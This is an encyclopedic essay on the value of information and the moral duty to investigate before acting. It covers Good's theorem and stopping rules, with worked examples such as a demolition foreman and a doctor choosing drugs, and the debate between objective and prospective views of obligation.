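# The value of information and the duty to investigate before acting

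## What it means to find out before acting

In decision theory, the value of information is how much a person facing a choice can expect to gain by learning something first. The duty to investigate is its counterpart in ethics, the obligation, where there is one, to learn that thing first. Both concern inquiry, which is anything a person does before a decision to learn something relevant to it, such as looking, testing, asking, or waiting for news. A doctor who orders a scan before operating is inquiring, and so is a driver who glances behind the car before reversing.

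Someone facing a risky choice can act, abstain, or inquire first. Inquiry takes time, effort or money, and it may not turn up anything useful. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, starts from the observation that whether and how to inquire are themselves choices, so theories of rational choice apply to them. The moral philosopher Holly Smith likewise notes that people often can, and should, defer a decision until they know more. But some checks take more time, effort or money than anything they could reveal would justify. To identify those checks, a person needs a way to compare the decision with the check to the decision without it.

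### Putting a number on information

The comparison starts from credence, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.005 that a building is occupied thinks there is a half-percent chance that someone is inside.

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty is that people should pick the option with the highest expected value. The numbers represent how strong the reasons are, financial or otherwise, to bring about each outcome.

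Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. After learning E, one's new credence in a claim is one's old credence in it given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule in two steps, without algebra. One first lowers the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again. If one remaining possibility was twice as likely as another before the evidence, it is still twice as likely afterward.

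The value of information is then the expected value of deciding after an inquiry minus the expected value of deciding without it, before anyone subtracts the cost of the inquiry:

Value of information = Σ P(e) × [highest EV(a | e)] − [highest EV(a)]

Here e stands for a possible result of the inquiry, P(e) for one's present credence in that result, and a for an act one could choose. EV(a) is the act's expected value on present credences, and EV(a | e) is its expected value after conditionalizing on e. The first term takes the expected value of the best act given each possible result and averages over the results, while the second is the expected value of the best act for someone who decides now. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define the value of information as the same difference and observe that it is never negative, which is the core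 of what philosophers call Good's theorem.

Analysts measure the difference in different units. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the highest price the decision-maker should pay to learn the answer. The example below uses a single scale of value for everything, so we can subtract what is lost by looking from what is gained.

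### The demolition example

A foreman is deciding whether to demolish a building. His credence that someone is inside is 0.005. Demolishing is worth 10 if the building is empty and −1000 if it is not, and calling the job off is worth 0 either way. The case resembles one in *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017), where a demolition worker brings down a building despite a 0.01 chance, or in another version a 0.8 chance, that someone is in it.

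If the foreman demolishes at once, the expected value is 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−1000) = 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, which is higher than the expected value of calling the job off.

Now suppose the foreman could learn the truth first. Textbooks call this perfect information, and van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, explain it with a clairvoyant who is never wrong. If the clairvoyant reports an empty building, the foreman demolishes it and gets 10. If the clairvoyant reports an occupant, he calls the job off and gets 0. Given his present credences, the expected value is 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 0 = 9.95, so perfect information is worth 9.95 − 4.95 = 5. No real inspection can be worth more than that. In a lecture for MIT's open courseware, de Neufville teaches this upper bound in detail and treats calculating the exact value of imperfect tests as an optional extra, which he does not think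 is very valuable in practice. The upper bound can be enough to decide, since the foreman can turn down a survey that costs 6 without asking how good it is.

Suppose the foreman can only get a sweep of the building that finds an occupant nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. Before the sweep there are three possibilities: the building is empty (0.995), it holds someone the sweep would find (0.0045), or it holds someone the sweep would miss (0.0005). A clear result rules out the second possibility. Rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to 1 gives a credence of about 0.0005, roughly 1 in 2000, that someone is inside, and the foreman goes ahead. If the sweep finds someone, he stops. This plan has an expected value of 9.95 − 0.0005 × 1000 = 9.45, so the sweep is worth 4.5.

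A second sweep catches nine-tenths of what the first missed, and a third catches nine-tenths of what remains. The figures below assume that each sweep costs 1.

| Sweeps | Expected value before costs | Added by the last sweep | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | – | 4.95 |
| 1 | 9.45 | 4.5 | 8.45 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.45 | 7.90 |
| 3 | 9.945 | 0.045 | 6.945 |

The best choice is a single sweep. A foreman who finds someone on the first sweep would not order a second, so the table slightly overstates the cost of two sweeps, but not by enough to change the result. The arithmetic also assumes that the sweeps fail independently. If the search dog cannot smell anything in the basement, a second sweep will miss it too, and is therefore worth less than 0.45, perhaps nothing.

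### When information is worth most

The sweep has value because one of its possible results would stop the demolition. If no result could change the foreman's decision, the sweep would have no value, however accurate it was. Suppose his credence that someone is inside were 0.1 instead of 0.005. Demolishing would then have an expected value of −91, and he would call the job off. A clear sweep would lower his credence to about 0.011, a far bigger shift than in the original case, but the expected value of demolishing would still be slightly negative. He would call the job off whatever the sweep found, so it would be worth nothing to him.

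De Lara and Gossner prove the general version, that information is worthless exactly when some act that is best beforehand stays best after every possible result. In their illustration, a safe option has a payoff of 2 in either of two states of the world, and it is the best choice for anyone whose credence in one of them lies between 1/3 and 4/5. Someone who starts at 1/2 gains nothing from evidence that could only move them to 0.4 or 0.6. Pettigrew gives the matching condition for when free evidence is strictly worth having: one must give positive credence to a result that would make another option look better than one's original choice.

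Information is therefore worth most to a decision-maker who is indifferent between the options, and less as the preference for one of them grows stronger. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows this for value measured in units of utility. The foreman is indifferent when his credence that the building is occupied is 10/1010, a little under 1%. The next table keeps his payoffs fixed and varies only that credence.

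| Credence that someone is inside | Best act without looking | Value of perfect information | Value of one sweep | Added by a second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | demolish | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.005 | demolish | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.0099 | either | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | call off | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | call off | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Being undecided about what to do is different from being unsure of the facts, as the table shows. A foreman with a credence of 0.5 is as unsure as anyone can be whether the building is occupied, but he has no doubt about what to do, and perfect information is worth no more to him than to a foreman who thinks the chance is 1 in 200. When one mistake is a hundred times worse than the other, information is most valuable at a credence far from 0.5.

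In the original example, repeated checks add 4.5, then 0.45, then 0.045. Returns usually diminish like this once a person has begun to learn something useful, but not always. In the row for a credence of 0.1, the first sweep is worth nothing and the second adds 8, because it takes two clear results to bring the risk low enough to go ahead. Economists have known of this effect since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that under their result, the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. In that case, since costless information never has negative value, any information that is useful at all must bring increasing returns over some range.

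How often this happens depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the evidence can be expected to move one's credences. If each amount arrives in the form most useful for the decision, even a small first amount has value, and further amounts never bring increasing returns. If it arrives in the least useful form, a small first amount is almost always worthless. The foreman can therefore stop too early if he evaluates sweeps one at a time and gives up at the first one worth less than it costs. At a credence of 0.1, he should evaluate two sweeps together, which cost at most 2 and are worth 8.

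### The costs of finding out

The cost of 1 assigned to a sweep so far includes delay as well as money for wages, equipment and the expert's fee. Pettigrew remarks that it makes sense to check the forecast before deciding about an umbrella, as long as checking does not take too long. The same condition applies when a crew is standing idle beside a crane hired by the hour. Some opportunities also lapse while people study them.

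Inquiry can harm the people it studies. In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach discusses a manager who must lay off either Max or Mina and thinks it just to lay off the less productive one. In one version, the manager can find out who is less productive only by violating their privacy. This harms Max and Mina, not the manager, even if the findings prove useless. Patients who take an untested drug in a trial are in a similar position, with more at stake.

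Investigating can also put other people at risk by delaying the next job. Suppose the foreman's crew is due next at a site where a damaged wall leans over a footpath, and every hour they are late brings a 0.1% chance that the wall kills a passer-by. If that death also counts as −1000, each hour of delay carries an expected loss of 1. A sweep that costs 1 in wages and takes four hours then loses 5 in total, more than the 4.5 it is worth, so the foreman does better to demolish at once. The risk from delay is easy to overlook because the people who bear it are usually somewhere else and have no part in the decision.

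### Rational, required, permitted

"Should the foreman sweep the building first?" can mean several things. It may be a question about rationality, namely whether the sweep serves his ends, given his credences and what he cares about. With the numbers above it does, since 8.45 is more than 4.95. But if he puts a stranger's death at −100 instead of −1000, the sweep is worth only 0.45, and it is rational for him to skip it.

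Most people would say that he morally ought to sweep anyway. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the everyday example of a driver who should make sure that nobody is standing behind the car before backing up to park. On Pongiglione's account, such obligations derive from existing ones, here the obligation not to harm people. Expected value can still help determine when they bind, provided the numbers represent moral importance and not what the agent wants. For the manager, Lee-Stronach assigns −1 to laying off the wrong person and 0 to laying off the right one. Deciding without investigating has an expected value of about −0.5, and deciding after an investigation that is 99% accurate has one of about −0.01, so the investigation is worth roughly 0.49 in moral terms.

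Lazar infers an agent's priorities from the risks they take, and this method shows how much a skipped check can reveal. If the foreman goes ahead with the demolition for a profit of 10 at a 0.5% risk of killing a person, rather than calling it off, he treats that death as at most 200 times as important as the profit. If he also declined a sweep costing 1 that would have removed nine-tenths of the risk, the ceiling drops to about 22 times the profit. A gamble that seemed tolerable looks much worse once we know how cheaply he could have avoided most of the risk. Philosophers also disagree about whether what one morally ought to do depends on the facts, known or not (the objective view), or on what is best in expectation given one's evidence (the prospective view), and the duty to investigate differs between the two views.

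What people may do to others in order to learn is a separate question. Suppose the foreman could replace the sweep with a quicker test, setting off a small charge and listening for a shout. The test might be inexpensive and very reliable, but it would injure the person it was meant to detect, who never agreed to it. A value-of-information calculation can include that injury and still come out in favour of the test. Someone can accept every figure in the calculation and still deny that the foreman may set off the charge.

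## The view that inquiry is justified when it is worth more than it costs

On the expected-value view, people should inquire when doing so has a higher expected value than anything else they could do, and stop when it no longer does. Pettigrew defends the strongest version of this view, which he calls "totalizing". On his account, the theory of rational choice is all we need to determine when it is rational to start, continue, drop or reopen an inquiry.

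The main support for the view is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision and often raises it. Pettigrew concludes that taking free evidence is always rationally permissible, and that people ought to take it if they think it might change their choice.

### Why free evidence never lowers expected value

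Ahmed and Salow explain the proof in *Don't Look Now* by comparing it to tax policy. Suppose the US government wants to maximize its citizens' total net income and has a menu of tax regimes to choose from. It could apply one regime to the whole country, or give each state whichever regime on the menu works best there. The state-by-state scheme cannot produce a lower total, because in every state it does at least as well as the nationwide regime, and everyone lives in exactly one state.

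Deciding without evidence is like choosing one policy for a whole country, because the same act has to serve for every possibility, whereas deciding after an inquiry is like choosing a policy for each state. Each possible result of the inquiry corresponds to a state, and one's credence in that result corresponds to the state's population.

Ahmed and Salow apply the proof to a bet that gains $1 if the horse Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. Before betting, the bettor can listen to a tipster for free. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor's credence in a win would be 0.7 after a forecast of a win and 0.4 after a forecast of a loss. Each cell below gives the probability of a forecast multiplied by the expected value of an act given that forecast.

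| | Tipster forecasts a win | Tipster forecasts a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Someone who decides now has to pick a row, and the best row is worth 0.10. Someone who listens first can pick the best cell in each column, which is worth 0.20 in all. The tip is therefore worth 10 cents. The general proof has four steps, with e again standing for a possible result and a for an act:

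1. An act's expected value now is the average of its expected values after each result, so EV(a) = Σ P(e) × EV(a | e). In the table, this is why each row adds up to the act's present expected value.
2. Someone who decides now gets the highest row total, which is the maximum over acts of Σ P(e) × EV(a | e). This is the maximum of the sums.
3. Someone who looks first gets the highest entry in each column, added across the columns. This is the sum of the maxima.
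4. Call the act that is best now a*. In every column, the highest entry is at least as high as the entry for a*, since a* is one of the candidates. Adding up the columns, the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums.

The two totals are equal only if a* stays among the best acts after every possible result, which is De Lara and Gossner's condition for worthless information. In the table, the whole gain comes from the second column, where the bettor avoids a bad bet. The proof works even if the tipster is unreliable, as long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable the tips are.

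### The sure-thing principle

Pettigrew gives a shorter route to the theorem through the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Savage imagines a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. In general, if someone would prefer one option to another on learning that a claim is true, and also on learning that it is false, they should prefer it before they learn which.

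Now let the two options be "look, then choose" and "choose now". After hearing the tip, the bettor chooses by their new credences, so by those credences their choice is at least as good as the one they would have made otherwise. This is true whatever the tipster forecasts, so by the sure-thing principle, the bettor should consider listening at least as good as choosing now, even before they hear the tip.

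Expected-value theory satisfies the principle because, by the first step of the proof, an act's present expected value is the average of its expected values after each result. So if one act has a higher expected value than another after every result, it also has a higher expected value now.

### True evidence that misleads

Someone can be glad to have investigated and still be worse off for it. In Pettigrew's example, a person chooses between staying indoors, which is worth 8 in any weather, and going outdoors, which is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. With a credence of 1/3 in each, going outdoors has an expected value of 7, so they stay in. If they first learn that it isn't raining, they divide their credence equally between sun and wind, the expected value of going outdoors rises to 10, and they go out. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of the 8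 they would have got by staying in.

| Weather | Choice without looking | Choice after looking | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | indoors (8) | outdoors (14) | 6 |
| Windy | indoors (8) | outdoors (6) | −2 |
| Rainy | indoors (8) | indoors (8) | 0 |

If it is windy, the evidence is true but leaves the person 2 worse off. But the three cases are equally likely, so looking gains an average of (6 − 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.33. The possible loss is no reason to refuse to look, because it occurs only when it is windy, and anyone who already knew it was windy would not need to look.

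More precise evidence would have prevented the loss. If the person could learn the exact weather, they would go out only in the sun, and the gain would be 2. This illustrates a general result that Pettigrew credits to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. If one free inquiry always rules out at least as much as another, it is worth at least as much.

### The question Good was answering

Good wrote his paper in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. In 1957 Ayer criticized the logical conception of probability, on which a probability is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. He imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from the probability given everything the bettor knows about the race, yet on the logical conception both are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the one based on more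 evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had laid down a principle of total evidence, which requires people to use all the evidence they have, but Ayer doubted that the logical conception could justify it. Torsell (2024) traces this problem and its history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Good's practical answer was that people who act on more evidence can expect to do better. His theorem is about collecting new evidence, while Carnap's principle is about evidence one already has. Good replied that evidence one already has is like a record, and that consulting the record is an observation. The theorem therefore applies if consulting the record takes almost no effort. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, also uses Good's proof to justify Carnap's principle.

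Several people had found the answer before Good. John Maynard Keynes raised much the same question in 1921 and called it highly perplexing. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, solved it in an unpublished two-page note, which Brian Skyrms discovered in the Ramsey archives in 1986. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces Ramsey's diagram, a curve showing the expected value of the best act at each level of credence. Evidence moves a person's credence up or down from where it started. Because the curve bends upwards, the average value of the two possible new points lies above it, on the straight line between them.

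The Red Rum bet works the same way, although its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, not a smooth curve. The best act is worth 0 at a credence of 0.4 and 0.40 at a credence of 0.7. At 0.55, halfway between them, the line joining those points is at 0.20, while the best act without a tip is worth only 0.10. Ramsey assumed that people can adjust their acts continuously, as they can the size of a bet, so his curve bends everywhere and any relevant evidence has some value.

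Hosiasson was the first to publish the argument, in 1931, after a year in Cambridge. She compared two people making the same series of bets, one with more information about each case than the other. In Torsell's illustration, they bet on flips of coins from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. The average is 50%, so two coins in five are red. If each bet wins or loses 1, someone who cannot see the colours has an expected gain of 0 per flip. Someone who can see them bets heads on red coins and tails on blue ones, and has an expected gain of 0.48.

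Hosiasson proved her result for repeated bets of this kind, while Good's proof covers decisions in general. Between the two, David Blackwell extended the result in a 1951 paper that became the standard reference in economics, and Savage proved a version of it in his 1954 book. Good claimed little originality for his note. He thought its main value was in connecting Carnap's principle to rational choice. He said seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had missed this connection when they discussed Ayer's problem.

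### When to stop

Inquiring is better than deciding now exactly when the value of the information is greater than the cost of the inquiry. Once the result is in, the person has new credences and faces the same comparison again. The resulting stopping rule is to keep inquiring as long as the next inquiry is worth more than it costs, and then act. What the person has already spent makes no difference, because they cannot get it back either way.

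*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Jonny, an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. If it is sunny he will sell fifty cones at a profit of $1 each, and if it rains he will sell none. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. A forecast that is always right would save him the $10 fee when it rains, which is half the time, so it is worth $5 to him. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50.

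How much Jonny ought to investigate depends on what he finds along the way. Suppose the forecaster is free and the service charges $2. Jonny should listen to the forecaster first. If the forecaster predicts sun, Jonny's credence in sun rises to 0.9. The service would then have only a one-in-ten chance of saving him $10, which makes it worth $1, so he should reserve the stall without paying for it. If the forecaster predicts rain, Jonny would stay at home without the service, with a one-in-ten chance of giving up $40. The service is then worth $4, so he should pay for it.

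The next inquiry can be the first step of a longer one. A foreman who needs two clear sweeps to go ahead gains nothing from the first alone. Pettigrew compares such cases to a course of dental treatment, in which some procedures make things worse for a while. The course can be worth starting if it does enough good overall, the patient is likely to finish it, and stopping halfway would not be too bad. People evaluating a first step should therefore consider how likely they are to take the later ones.

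The stopping rule also explains why checking twice can be sensible. Pulling on a door again a minute after locking it can hardly raise one's credence that it is locked, because the second pull will almost certainly have the same result as the first. It can still be worth doing when a great deal depends on the lock and the walk back is short. It can also be rational to abandon an inquiry that was worth starting. In Pettigrew's example, a detective is working through 24 hours of security footage because they assumed DNA testing would be expensive. If they learn that it is cheap, they should switch to it.

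Some people want accurate beliefs for their own sake as well as for making decisions. Pettigrew allows for this by setting an exchange rate between accuracy and practical value. Someone who cares only about the decision should stop inquiring when no evidence they could reasonably gather would change that decision, while someone who also values accuracy may have reason to continue. The rule as stated also leaves out the effort of calculating what an inquiry is worth.

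### Paying for moral research

The method described above covers ignorance of facts, such as whether it will rain. MacAskill and colleagues extend it to ignorance about morality. They define moral information as anything, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience, that ought to change a person's credence in some fundamental moral claim. They calculate its value in the same way, except that the numbers represent the strength of the moral reasons for an option.

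Their main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can buy malaria nets, which provide one year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or she can fund campaigns for cage-free farming, which let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year for every $100. She is 99% sure that this improvement has no moral value, and has a 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year for each hen. If it is worth that much, the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy human years. The expected value of the campaigns is 38,000 years, so on her present credences she should buy nets.

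If she could learn the moral truth, there is a 99% chance that she would buy nets anyway and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. Moral certainty is therefore worth 37,000 years to her, or $3.7 million at $100 a year. If she had to pay for the research out of the $10 million, she could justify spending up to $2.7 million, because each remaining dollar would do 1.37 times as much good in expectation.

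Real moral inquiry doesn't deliver certainty, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If she thinks the balance of philosophical opinion is right 90% of the time, finding out what it favours is worth about $2.3 million. At 75%, it is worth about $300,000. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because it could raise her credence that the hens' welfare matters only to 2.3%, and she needs a credence of about 2.6% before she should switch.

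The reliability of moral study may be the hardest number to estimate. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often past study has changed one's mind and how much those changes improved one's decisions. They concede that a person who often changes their mind may just be overconfident about each new argument, but add that overconfidence also keeps people from giving up views they should give up.

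The result also depends on how the two moral views compare. In the example, a year of healthy human life has the same value on both. But MacAskill and colleagues point out elsewhere in the book that animals may count for more relative to humans either because animals matter more than we thought or because humans matter less. Suppose that, if the hens' welfare does matter, a human year is worth only a hundredth of what the foundation's head had supposed. Learning that it does would then gain her far less, and moral certainty would be worth about $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. The value-of-information method cannot settle which comparison is right, and MacAskill and colleagues leave that largely to moral argument. They make a good case that moral research can be worth a great deal, but their estimates are only as reliable as the moral assumptions behind them.

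### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so anyone who thinks free evidence can do harm must reject one of its premises. Among other things, the proof assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected value, updates by conditionalization, and is certain of doing both after the evidence comes in. Skyrms gives two examples of people who don't meet these conditions and so have no reason to want free evidence. One is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available.

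The evidence must also be true, and exactly one of its possible results must be true however the world turns out. "Raining" and "not raining" meet the second condition, but "sunny or windy" and "windy or rainy" do not, since both are true when it is windy.

Investigating must not affect the outcome. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to make sure it is dry, so it can't be used when it is needed.

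Finally, the evidence must be free. Ahmed and Salow count as a cost anything the decision-maker regards as one, so few real inquiries meet this condition.

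## Whether ignorance changes what one ought to do

The objective and prospective views disagree about whether ignorance changes what people morally ought to do. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman formulates the objective view as the claim that people ought to do whatever is actually their best option. "Best" can mean best by any moral theory, whether it ranks acts by their consequences, the rights they respect or the virtues they display. Zimmerman defends the prospective view, on which what people ought to do depends on the expected value of their options given their evidence.

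The duty to investigate is a good test of whether ignorance changes what people ought to do. People investigate because they are ignorant, so if their ignorance makes no difference, it is unclear how they could ever be obliged to investigate.

### The drug case and the miners case

Zimmerman's main example adapts a case by Donald Regan and Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can give him drug A, drug B, drug C or nothing. She knows that B would partly cure him and that without treatment he will have the complaint for good. She also knows that one of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him. A is in fact the cure, but her evidence is evenly balanced between the two possibilities.

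On the objective view, Jill ought to give A, but almost everyone thinks she should give B. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets out the argument that Zimmerman bases on this reaction. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, and a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give B. But if the objective view is true, giving B is wrong, and Jill knows this because she knows that one of the other drugs is better. Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

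Ordinary uncertainty would not be enough for this argument. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Zimmerman's later work contrasts Jill with a doctor who can prescribe penicillin or do nothing, and who cannot tell whether the penicillin would cure the patient or poison him. If that doctor plays safe, he may be doing what is objectively wrong, but unlike Jill, he doesn't believe that he is.

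The miners case has the same structure. One hundred miners are all in Shaft A or all in Shaft B, with even odds, and the water is rising. A rescuer can block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns ten. The rescuer should block neither, because that saves 90 for certain, while blocking one saves 50 on average. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, say the case refutes the principle that people never ought, given their evidence, to do what they know is objectively wrong. It also refutes the advice to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. That advice favors blocking a shaft, which has an even chance of being objectively right, over blocking neither, which has no chance.

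### Adding a test

Now suppose Jill can first run a test that shows for certain which drug is the cure. Let a full cure be worth 100, a partial cure 80, no treatment 0 and death −1000, and let the test cost 5 in delay and discomfort. (Zimmerman's own figures for the original case are 50, 40, 0 and −100, which also favour B.)

| Option | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Value it would actually have |
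|---|---|---|
| Give A untested | −450 | 100 |
| Give C untested | −450 | −1000 |
| Give B | 80 | 80 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then give the cure | 95 | 95 |

The test raises the expected value of Jill's decision from 80 to 100 before subtracting its cost, so it is worth 20. She ought to test on the prospective view, but on the objective view it seems she ought not to, because giving A straight away would be better by 5.

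This result does not depend on the figures. As long as the test costs anything, it can only lead Jill to a drug that she could have given without that cost. The foreman deciding whether to sweep a building is in the same position. He would do better to skip the sweep and either demolish the building at once, if it is empty, or call off the job at once, if someone is inside. The objective view therefore seems to imply that nobody ever ought to spend money or time on information whose only use is to help them choose. Muñoz and Spencer allow an exception when the aim of the act is itself to remove ignorance, for instance because knowledge is good in its own right, but Jill's aim is to treat John.

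### Replies on behalf of the objective view

An inquiry is an act with its own effects, so an objectivist can compare what would actually happen with the test and without it. If Jill would otherwise lose patience and give C, testing saves John's life. If she would otherwise play it safe and give B, testing leaves him better off by 15. Testing makes things worse only if she would otherwise give A.

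Whether this reply works depends on an older dispute, which Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* describes as one about how a person's future decisions bear on their present obligations. Possibilists, including Zimmerman, hold that people ought to take the best course open to them, whether or not they would see it through. Actualists judge an act by what would in fact follow. The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepted he would never write it, which is worse than declining. Jackson and Robert Pargetter concluded that he ought to accept and write, but that he ought not to accept. An objectivist who follows them can say that Jill ought to test, but must add that she ought to give A untested, and she cannot do both. Oddly, her duty to test would also disappear if she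 happened to be someone who would pick A by luck.

An objectivist can instead count checking among people's duties. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) points out that objectivists can accept that a journalist ought to double-check a claim before publishing it, even though she would have no such duty if she already knew the claim was true. The duty depends on her ignorance about the claim, but she has it whether or not she is aware of the reasons for checking. A doctor might likewise owe patients a test before giving them a drug that could kill them. This gives the right answer in Jill's case, but it makes her ignorance part of the reason she has the duty. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* defines objectivism strictly, as the view that nothing about how the world seems to a person helps to make their act right or wrong, and under that definition this position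 is no longer objectivist.

Graham defends the strict view, with qualifications, by separating wrongness from blame. In his example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, but has no way of knowing that the switch is wired to a bomb that will kill twenty people. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch is wrong but that Chen is blameless, and even that Chen would deserve blame for refusing to help. By the same reasoning, Jill would act slightly wrongly by testing, but would deserve blame for not testing.

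Graham's everyday example of blameless wrongdoing is someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's identical jacket. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, doubts that this is morally wrong, and compares it to taking a wrong turn on the way to the party. Spelman thinks it would be morally wrong to find something unfamiliar in the pockets and drive home anyway. An objectivist can answer that the owner has a right to the jacket whatever anyone believes, and Spelman can answer that rights depend on evidence too, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

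Graham also replies that a standard of rightness need not be a complete guide to decisions. Someone who cares only about their own well-being might think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. That theory doesn't refer to anyone's evidence, but they can still use it under uncertainty by combining its evaluations of the possible outcomes with a theory of rational choice. Jill can do the same with an objective moral theory, and she will find that testing comes out at 95. Critics may object that some of the guidance then comes from the theory of choice. Graham answers that applying a subjective moral theory also takes something beyond the theory itself, if only some deductive logic. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the objective view is useless in practice, but it does not yet explain how a conscientious doctor could knowingly do wrong.

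Graham rejects Zimmerman's picture of conscientiousness. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* describes a conscientious person as more concerned to avoid an act the more wrong it is. Suppose an act's wrongness is how far it falls short of the best available option. Testing is then wrong by 5 and giving B by 20, while guessing is wrong by either 0 or 1100, an average of 550. A doctor who wants to minimize her expected wrongdoing will test, although she knows that testing is wrong. This answers Zimmerman's argument because it explains why a conscientious person would accept a small, certain wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one.

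It also brings Graham very close to Zimmerman. An act's expected shortfall is the value of the best option, averaged over the ways things might be, minus the act's expected value. The first figure is the same whatever Jill does, so the act with the lowest expected wrongness is always the act with the highest expected value. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, makes a similar objection to an earlier paper of Graham's. If degrees of wrongness are quantities, she argues, they work like degrees of badness, and Graham has restated the prospective view in clumsier words. If they are only a ranking, nobody can tell how much risk of a worse wrong to accept to avoid a lesser one.

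Mason's own argument for the prospective view is that goodness comes in degrees. Winning a tennis match does not, so a player who cares only about winning should turn down a strategy that is sure to earn many points but lose the match, and gamble on one that might win it. A doctor who cared only about achieving the best possible result would likewise refuse the test, because once Jill has spent 5 on it, that result is out of reach, whereas guessing has an even chance of achieving it. But a patient who is nearly as well off as possible has almost everything a doctor could want for him, while a dead patient has none of it. If what matters is how well John does, the risk to him helps determine what is right.

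### The new miners puzzle

Both sides can accept that people should sometimes do what they know is objectively wrong. Muñoz and Spencer also argue that when people know they objectively ought to do something, it does not always mean that they should do it.

Suppose the miners are in Shaft A, so the rescuer objectively ought to block Shaft A. If someone ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, they ought to do the other as well. For example, if you ought to call your aunt, you ought to call someone. Blocking Shaft A involves blocking a shaft, so the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft. The same reasoning applies if the miners are in Shaft B. The rescuer can follow it without knowing where the miners are, and so knows for certain that they objectively ought to block a shaft, even though they ought not to block one given their evidence.

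Jill is in a similar position. She knows that she objectively ought to give one of the two strong drugs without testing, but it would be reckless of her to do so.

An actualist can resist the step from "the rescuer ought to block Shaft A" to "the rescuer ought to block a shaft". If the rescuer would block the wrong one, blocking a shaft would be a disaster, and it seems wrong to say they ought to do it. Muñoz and Spencer reply that someone who knew all the facts would recommend blocking a shaft when recommending Shaft A. But they concede that "yes" would be bad advice to a rescuer who asked only whether to block a shaft and learned nothing more.

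It doesn't help to say that only knowledge of fully specific duties should guide people. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's cases, climbers are freezing in one of two caves, and a rescue leader doesn't know which. Whichever cave the team tries first, taking snowmobiles will save ten more people. The leader should obviously send the snowmobiles, even without knowing which cave the team objectively ought to try first. Snowmobiles make the outcome better wherever the team goes, whereas blocking a shaft may save everyone or no one. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that knowledge of how good the outcomes would be guides people, and that objective "oughts" have no authority of their own. This is less damaging to Graham's position than to a simpler objectivism, since his conscientious person already weighs how wrong each option might be.

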